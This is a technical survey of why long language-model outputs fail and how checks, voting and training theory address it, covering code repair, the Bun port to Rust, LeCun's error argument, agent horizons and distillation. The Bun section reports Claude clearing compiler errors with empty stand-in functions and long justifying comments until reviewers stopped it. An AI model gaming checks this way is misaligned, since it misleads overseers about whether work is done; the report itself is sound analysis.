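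*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that looking up real packages before answering reduced the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Always choosing the most probable token reduced it to 19.3%, and one decoding method meant to improve factual accuracy raised it to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks every name that is not in a registry during decoding, but the list of allowed names must exclude packages that attackers have registered.

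### Generate, run and repair

Code is easier to check than most structured outputs, because a computer can reject many bad programs without a correct one for comparison. A compiler finds syntax and type errors, and tests find wrong results. An agent can therefore write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again until nothing fails.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* measured how much test results help GPT-5.2 repair code. The table shows how often the model fixed a program with and without a record of the test run.

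| Source of the buggy program | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| A language model, with human edits | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.3% | 50.4% |

Test results more than doubled the success rate on unedited programs from the two smaller models. They did not change GPT-5.2's success rate on human bugs, but two other models gained about 5 points.

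A failed test shows that something is wrong but not where. *VIBEPASS* (2026) found that the main obstacle for 12 leading models was working out what the fault might be, rather than writing the tests or the corrected code. Tests that a model wrote for itself were at least as useful as tests from elsewhere. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that most complex errors remained unresolved after repeated rounds of repair.

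The loop also cannot catch wrong programs that pass its tests. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the tests, and 50% fail. Retrying until an attempt passes raises the share of correct programs from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. The other 40% are wrong, and more attempts don't change this, because these programs pass the same tests as the correct ones.

Weak tests are common. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, found a larger gap on longer tasks. They had agents build 36 programs in a total of 196 stages, extending their own code at each stage without seeing the tests. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, passed the tests of the main functions at 66.8% of the stages, but passed all the tests for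 the new features at 28.1%. It passed both those and the tests from earlier stages at 14.8%.

### The Bun port

With strong checks, even a very long output can be mostly right. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 did this in 11 days, at a cost of around $165,000.

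Sumner first worked with Claude on a guide for translating each Zig pattern, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For every file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same piece of memory twice.

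The next check was the Rust compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner's system sorted them by component and assigned them as jobs. At first Claude removed some errors by replacing the functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours.

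The next step was to run Bun's own tests, which are in TypeScript and so work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux they make about 1.4 million checks. When the full suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. After confirming that the tests were really running, Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

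The old program defined the right behaviour in every detail, and years of work had gone into the tests. Few projects start with this much help, and an agent that writes something new has neither an old program to match nor existing tests.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude put a necessary step inside a Rust check that the compiler removes from release versions, so the step ran during development but not for users. In another, a temporary value of 64 stayed where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects reached.

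Sumner has fixed all 19, but works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so is not a neutral source. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the port works in practice, having inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found signs that it was running on the Rust version. After the merge, Bun's developers also began continuously testing its parsers on automatically generated inputs, which had led to about 15 more proposed fixes after 100 billion runs.

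## Whether accuracy falls exponentially with length (from 2023)

The Bun port is hard to reconcile with a claim that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made in March 2023. He argued that autoregressive language models are "doomed" because their chance of giving a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length.

### LeCun's argument

Picture the acceptable answers to a prompt as a tree, in which every branch is a prefix that can still grow into an acceptable answer. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun defined e as the probability that a generated token leaves this tree. If the model can never return, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

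P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, the formula gives 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but thought that only non-autoregressive models could remove the problem. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he was still showing the formula in September 2025, on a slide with the words "assuming independence of errors".

The tree contains every acceptable answer, so the argument doesn't require the model to match one reference answer. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions the argument does need: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from them. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses.

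For a single prompt, the argument can do without independence. Let e_t be the probability of leaving the tree at token t, given that the output is still in it. By the chain rule,

P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_n)

How fast success falls depends on how e_t changes as the output grows. If every e_t stays above some fixed positive level, success falls at least exponentially. If e_t = 1/(t + 1), success falls only to 1/(n + 1), and if e_t shrinks fast enough, success levels off above zero.

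Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends on the kind of output. If only the last line of a solution counts, a wrong step that the model later retracts doesn't make the output wrong. In a JSON record or a sequence of tags, the model cannot retract anything, so a single wrong value makes the whole output wrong.

### Decisive tokens and self-correction

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens follow almost automatically from the text around them. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. Their formula treats these k key tokens separately:

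P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Suppose that in an output of 1,000 tokens, 90 key tokens each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest are always right. The whole output is then correct 40% of the time. If every token instead had a 0.09% chance of being wrong, the output would be correct 41% of the time, so concentrating the errors in a few tokens has little effect on overall accuracy by itself.

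Success falls exponentially with length n unless the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, success levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows this slowly, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential.

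*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) links the accumulated error to how output tokens depend on each other. The error has an upper bound when tokens depend only on nearby ones, and a lower bound when they depend on distant ones. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence, but large programs may not qualify, because a function call and its definition can be in different files.

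The other main reply is that models can correct themselves. Miranda proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an output that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. After many steps, the chance of being on track approaches r / (e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, this is about 91% for long outputs, while LeCun's formula gives 37% after 100 steps. The 91% is the chance of being on track at the end, and it includes outputs that went wrong earlier and recovered.

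Recovery is less certain when the model has to find its own mistakes. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison of three older models, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed 16.7%. The strongest model's errors may have been harder to find.

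### Small gains in step accuracy

LeCun's formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this horizon is about 69 steps when p = 99% and 693 when p = 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look minor on a single-step test, makes the horizon ten times as long.

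The formula assumes constant accuracy and no recovery. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. A turn counted as accurate if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one error didn't make every later turn count as inaccurate.

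The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would still have been 86% after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

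### Planted mistakes

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length itself caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors into the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a history of mistakes with more mistakes. He and colleagues found that a model's own prefixes did little harm in the free text they studied, but a running total has only one right value at each turn.

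Length alone barely reduced the accuracy of larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. They may also have worked out each turn afresh because the conversation didn't keep their earlier reasoning. Ordinary models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step, which suggests that training matters. Removing the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

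### How many steps models can complete

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and searched for the largest number of words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table gives the constant step accuracy that each result would imply under the horizon formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
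|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six steps. The models in the table date from 2025 and are several generations old, but nobody seems to have published step counts for their successors.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks of other kinds. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates chains of physical events in 3D. On 13-stage chains, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run in Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the decline depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

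More reasoning doesn't help with every kind of step. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions in long projects. GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.2 points less accurate at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, while GPT-5.6 Luna was 2.2 points more accurate. The models already reasoned longest about the hardest decisions, and accuracy was lower when the deciding evidence appeared only in much later work. These results support the view that errors concentrate in a few decisive choices, but those choices may also be the hardest to improve.

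### A counter that never recovers

Keeping a running total takes several abilities at once. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested three abilities separately in Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, over 400 steps. At each step, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed, then copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

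Over 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The rise came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. The model got no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

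The counter was less robust than this suggests. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, but the text had no clear effect on copying and adding. In another experiment, Serval changed one line of the model's earlier output so that the counter was 10 too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before each later record, the model returned to the right value within two steps in every run.

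A single reminder was less reliable. In a test with irrelevant text before every record, the model recovered for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but relapsed in 4 of those 8.

After the planted error, the model still added 1 correctly at each step. The mistake persisted, as in LeCun's no-recovery assumption, but it did not make new mistakes more likely, so there was no self-conditioning. The experiments cover one small model and a very simple counter, and the reminders came from a program that always had the true count.

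### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were 17% to 25% of their 50% horizons.

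Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

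But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves can't support that conclusion, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Agents then succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks and at (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of two-hour tasks, instead of 0.5² = 25%. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant failure rates but different difficulties, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53. A rate that rises within each task can produce the same curve.

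Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the failure rate within each task is constant. In the example, the chance that two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is also 41%. If the rate is constant and difficulty is distributed the same way at every length, two successes at length t are exactly as likely as one success at length 2t. If the two successes are more likely, the rate must rise on at least part of the range.

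In METR's data, this test suggested a rising rate for nearly all the leading models. But when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were based on timing people, the test no longer clearly suggested a rising rate for any of the ten models in METR's newer dataset.

The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this assumption by giving models that reasoned before answering chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

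In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's drop and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. For at least some chains, the risk of a first error was also higher in the second half of the longer tasks. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a constant error rate, even though it prevented self-conditioning in the running-sum task.

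### A million steps without an error

If a longer context makes each step less reliable, one remedy is to start each step with a fresh context. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of 2025 that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

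In the system of Meyerson and colleagues, each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns its move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote chooses correctly with probability

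1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is this number to the power of 1,048,575.

| Required lead k | Whole puzzle solved, p = 99% | Whole puzzle solved, p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

With k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, the system made every move correctly. LeCun's formula still applies, but e is now the error rate of the vote rather than that of a single answer. That rate falls exponentially as k rises, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total computation grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

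Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and separate attempts rarely make the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The steps being voted on also have to be small. If each call made many moves, two attempts would seldom agree on all of them, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the strategy is known and a short description of the position contains everything needed for the next step. A large program is harder to divide because its files depend on each other.

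### Where the assumptions fail

The clearest departures from a constant error rate occur when the context grows or, in models that don't reason first, fills with the model's own mistakes. These departures make long outputs less reliable than LeCun's formula predicts. The rate is closest to constant when every step starts from a short, correct description of the current state. In the Hanoi experiment, the error rate per step barely changed as the number of disks increased. If the rate fell during a task, long tasks would be easier than the formula predicts, but METR's data don't establish that this happens.

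Errors are not independent across tasks, because some tasks are much harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Because failures cluster in the hard tasks, more long tasks succeed than the average error rate would suggest. Retrying and voting also help less, since new attempts tend to fail on the same tasks.

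The assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake fails when a test, a compiler or a reliable reminder exposes the mistake and the model can still change its answer. The assumption holds when the output format prevents revision. It also held for Serval's counter, where the model's only record of the count was the previous line it had written.

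## What next-token training can guarantee for long outputs (from 2024)

LeCun's formula and Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound both take the error rate per token as given, so neither shows how low that rate will be after training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, teacher forcing limits the error over a whole output to an amount that does not depend on the output's length. When those conditions hold, the average error per token must fall as outputs get longer.

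### From single tokens to whole sequences

Teacher forcing usually minimises log loss, the negative log probability of each correct token. By the chain rule, these losses add up to the negative log probability of the whole sequence. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the model under which the complete training sequences are most probable.

The worst case behind the quadratic bound is a learner that goes wrong at the first step 10% of the time and never recovers. This learner gives each training sequence only 0.9 times the probability that a faultless model would. Over 1,000 training sequences, its log-likelihood is lower by 1,000 × ln(1/0.9), or about 105, so maximum likelihood picks the faultless model instead if the class contains one.

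Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution P over whole sequences and the model's distribution Q:

D²(P, Q) = Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no output in common. If AB and CD are each right half the time and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, D² is about 0.01 and D is about 0.1.

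With probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood achieves

D² ≤ 2 log(|class| / δ) / n

where n is the number of training sequences and |class| is the number of models that training can choose from. The length of the sequences does not appear.

The distance also limits how much quality the model can lose. For any score between 0 and 1, the model's average is at most D below the true distribution's. In the example, a score of 1 for CD and 0 for AB averages 0.5 under the true distribution and 0.4 under the model, so the drop is almost exactly D.

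If every input has a single right output, the loss is at most 4R × D², where R is the highest possible total score. The proof compares the model with the expert it copies. Both are in the same state until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the expert's outputs or the model's. Moving from the expert's states to the model's therefore doesn't add the extra factor of length that it added in the quadratic bound.

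For a class of a million models, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0037. A score between 0 and 1 then drops by at most 6.1 percentage points, or 1.5 if each input has one right output, regardless of output length. Neural networks form a far larger class. For simpler models with d adjustable parameters and n training sequences, the bound is roughly d/n. A language model can have more parameters than its training data has documents, in which case a bound of this form guarantees nothing. The result is useful for showing that the bound doesn't depend on output length, rather than for its numerical values.

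### The conditions

The guarantee requires the class to contain the true distribution. Theorists call such a problem well specified, or realisable.

The model must also share its parameters across steps, as a transformer does by using the same weights at every position. If each step had its own model, the number of combinations of models would multiply with every step, so log |class| would grow in proportion to length and the bound would grow with it.

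Finally, the total score must have a fixed maximum, as when an answer earns one point for being correct. If each of H steps can earn a point, the maximum score R equals H, and the loss grows linearly with length when there is one right output. When the data are random, keeping the total loss below a fixed number can require on the order of H² training sequences. As a share of the maximum score, however, this loss does not grow with length. Under the same conditions, even DAgger cannot improve on these bounds in general.

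### Tests on walking, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training one network to copy an expert network with the same architecture, which ensured that the model class contained the expert. They varied the number of steps and scaled the scores so that the expert's average score never exceeded 1.

Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 500 hardly changed the performance gap between the expert and the model trained to copy it in a simulated walking task, and slightly narrowed the gap in the Atari game Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. In a driving task, the gap grew slightly with length.

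The one task resembling language gave the least favourable result. The expert was a small transformer that closed a sequence of round, square and curly brackets in the right order, and the model trained to imitate it fell further short of it as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert, and so a larger model class. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. This product grew with sequence length, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

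They suggest that errors in long generated text come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. They also leave open whether Hellinger distance is a good indicator of a language model's performance in practice.

### When no model in the class is right

A small model trained to imitate a much larger one may be unable to represent the larger one's distribution. The problem is then misspecified, and one can only ask that training come close to the best model in the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write this goal as

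D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best model in the class) + an error that vanishes with more data

They show that with log loss, C can be of order H. If the best model has a D² of 0.001, the trained model's D² can be of order 1 at 1,000 tokens, even with unlimited data. If some model in the class gives zero probability to something that occurs, no finite C is enough. Foster and colleagues had shown that the guarantee again does not depend on length if the best model is close to the truth by a stricter measure, which heavily penalises outputs that are much rarer under the model than in the data.

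Changing the loss used for each token doesn't remove the factor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that sums separate losses for each step can have a C of order H. Their proof uses a class with no shared parameters, in which the best model's error is only 2^−H. At 100 steps that is about 10^−30, so even a hundredfold increase would be harmless. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it isn't evidence that real models suffer serious damage.

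The training data contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator compares each pair of models in the class on whole sequences, using a score that stays bounded however improbable a sequence is. This keeps C constant regardless of sequence length, but the method must solve a minimisation and a maximisation together, which is impractical for large classes.

### A rare context that dominates the loss

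Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a small example of how log loss goes wrong. A model with a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, writes H binary digits in response to one of two contexts:

- The common context has probability 1 − 1/H. The right output is a series of fair coin flips, and the model writes each 1 with probability σ(θ/√H).
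- The rare context has probability 1/H. The right output is all ones, and the model writes each 1 with probability σ(θ).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which is 0.5 at t = 0 and 0.73 at t = 1.

With θ = 0, the model flips fair coins in both contexts. This is exactly right in the common context and wrong in the rare one, so its D² is at most 2/H. No other value of θ does noticeably better on long sequences.

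Log loss is nevertheless lowest at θ = 1. When θ = 0, each of the H digits in the rare context has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The context has probability 1/H, so it contributes 0.69 to the overall loss at any length. Raising θ to 1 reduces this contribution to 0.31. In the common context, the same change makes each digit's probability slightly wrong, which adds about 0.12 in total. The overall loss therefore falls by about 0.25.

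This doesn't help in the rare context. With 100 digits, the probability of writing all ones rises from about 10^−30 to about 2 × 10^−14, so the model will still almost never do it. It also makes the outputs in the common context worse. With 10,000 digits, the model writes 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000. This excess is half a standard deviation, which is enough to lower some scores that depend on the count by about 20 percentage points.

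| Digits | D² with θ = 0 | D² with θ = 1, the log-loss choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 | 309 |

This happens because log loss adds up over the whole sequence, so a context with probability 1/H can add a constant amount to the loss but at most 2/H to D². Exposure bias isn't a cause, because the model's probability for each digit doesn't depend on the digits before it. More data or better optimisation wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and the exact minimum of the loss.

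### The square-root bounds

Jiang and colleagues then ask how small C can be for an efficient "proper" learner, which must return a model from the class. In their setting, such a model uses one set of parameters for all positions and contexts. They study models that generate binary digits and compute each digit's probability from a weighted sum of d fixed features.

Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves a C of order min(d, √H). For 10,000 digits and many features, that C is of order 100, whereas log loss can have a C of order 10,000. In the example above, d is 1, so the algorithm's error stays of order 1/H, plus an error that more data removes.

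The algorithm reduces the weight of the few training sequences that would pull the parameters furthest. This alone could discard too much information, so the algorithm adds back a fraction τ of the unweighted update. If poorly fitted sequences have total probability α, the two parts contribute errors of about α/τ and τHα. These are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H × α. The method overcomes the barrier of Rohatgi and colleagues because it weights whole sequences instead of summing a separate loss for each step.

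No efficient proper learner can achieve a C below order √H for every number of features, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve all problems in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof converts a hard graph-labelling problem into a learning problem. A wrong labelling shifts the expected number of ones by about one standard deviation, so a learner with a much smaller C could be used to determine whether a good labelling exists.

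Nobody knows whether an efficient improper learner, which may return a model outside the class, could beat √H. A result by Rohatgi and colleagues also covers improper learners, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption and rules out only factors that grow more slowly than any power of H.

### Whether the distance measure creates the problem

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H arises only because error is measured in Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole-sequence distributions, which log loss minimises. The table compares how the two measures depend on length when the model shares its parameters across steps.

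| Measure | Factor C under misspecification | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | Order H for log loss | No growth with length |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Constant | Order H |

More data can reduce the error in the last column but not the factor C, so Xu and colleagues consider the second row preferable.

The rare-context example shows why "artefact" is too strong. Minimizing log loss there finds the θ with the lowest divergence, so C is 1. But that divergence is about 0.44 however long the sequence is, which guarantees only that a score between 0 and 1 drops by less than 0.47. With θ = 0, no such score drops by more than 1/H. Coming close to the lowest divergence in the class guarantees little when even that divergence is large. Hellinger distance is the better guide here if the goal is good average output quality.

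### Optimisation and precision

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues still holds when optimisation is imperfect, but the error it allows for is measured over a whole sequence. If training ends with an average log loss 0.001 per token above the minimum, the excess is 1 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens, and the bound becomes useless. Length can therefore matter again even when the model class contains the true distribution.

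Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, had observed such an effect in simulated walking. They trained on ample data, with a class of models that included the expert. The error on single actions fell smoothly during training, but the score over 1,000 steps swung sharply, sometimes between one update and the next. Noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network using a few examples at a time, caused the swings. Using fresh data at every update did not stop them, but averaging the network's weights over recent updates greatly reduced them.

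Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, which most of these theorems ignore. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a different kind of guarantee that accounts for it. The guarantee covers recurrent networks and uses testers, which are smaller networks used to distinguish k generated tokens from k real ones. If a tester succeeded, a slightly larger network could use it to reweight the model's outputs and lower the loss. So once enlarging the network no longer lowers the loss enough, no tester up to a given size can succeed by more than a small margin. The required network size and number of bits per unit grow polynomially with k and don't depend on the document's length.

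However, the generated tokens in this theorem always follow a real prefix, so the theorem limits how far errors can build up within k tokens, but not over a long document that the model writes alone. It also assumes that training comes close to the lowest loss for each network size, and it allows computing time to grow exponentially with k.

### Large language models

These theorems concern training on sequences drawn from the distribution the model should reproduce. They don't cover models that reason before they answer, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to a right answer, whether or not it resembles any text in the training data.

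It is also unclear whether large models are misspecified in the sense that matters here, though they probably cannot represent all text exactly. Cao and Vempala give the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its author could have chosen the primes first and multiplied them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers.

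But the misspecification results compare the trained model with the best one in the class, and even the best may be far from the true distribution over long documents. Suppose the tokens are independent and the best model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is 0.001 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, D² is then 1.99, almost the maximum of 2, so any guarantee of the form C × D² is practically useless, even with C = 1. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this notion of misspecification is meaningful for training on general text.

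Coverage is a weaker requirement than a close match to the true distribution. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures it by the chance that a sequence from the true distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution. If this chance is low, the model can produce a good answer within about N attempts, provided the training data contain good answers often enough. When the model class contains the true distribution, the bound on this chance for maximum likelihood doesn't grow with length, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence can. Maximum likelihood can also keep the chance low in some severely misspecified cases. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the bound does depend on length, but rescaling the gradients removes this dependence in simple models. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence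 at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not change.

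## Training language models on their own outputs (from 2023)

Teacher forcing trains a model on a fixed set of outputs that people or other models wrote. Many developers now add a stage called on-policy distillation, in which a language model writes its own training outputs and a second model corrects them token by token. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is often larger.

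### The procedure

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the method:

1. The student writes an output for a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the output and, at every prefix, computes how probable it finds each possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. The loss measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's at each of these prefixes.
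4. An update to the student's weights reduces the loss, and the next round uses new outputs from the updated student.

For a prompt x and a student output y of T tokens, the loss is

L = (1/T) Σ_t D(teacher, student | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

averaged over prompts and outputs, where D is a divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token. Each update treats the prefixes as given and ignores that new weights will lead to new prefixes, which keeps training stable.

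On-policy distillation is DAgger with the teacher as the expert and the student's prefixes as the states. A human expert could not practically label millions of prefixes, but a teacher model can, and it provides a probability distribution over next tokens instead of a single action. The method also avoids the problem in scheduled sampling where a model can be trained to write "I took a walk walk", because a competent teacher would favour a full stop after "I took a walk".

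### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two versions are

forward: Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

reverse: Σ_v q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

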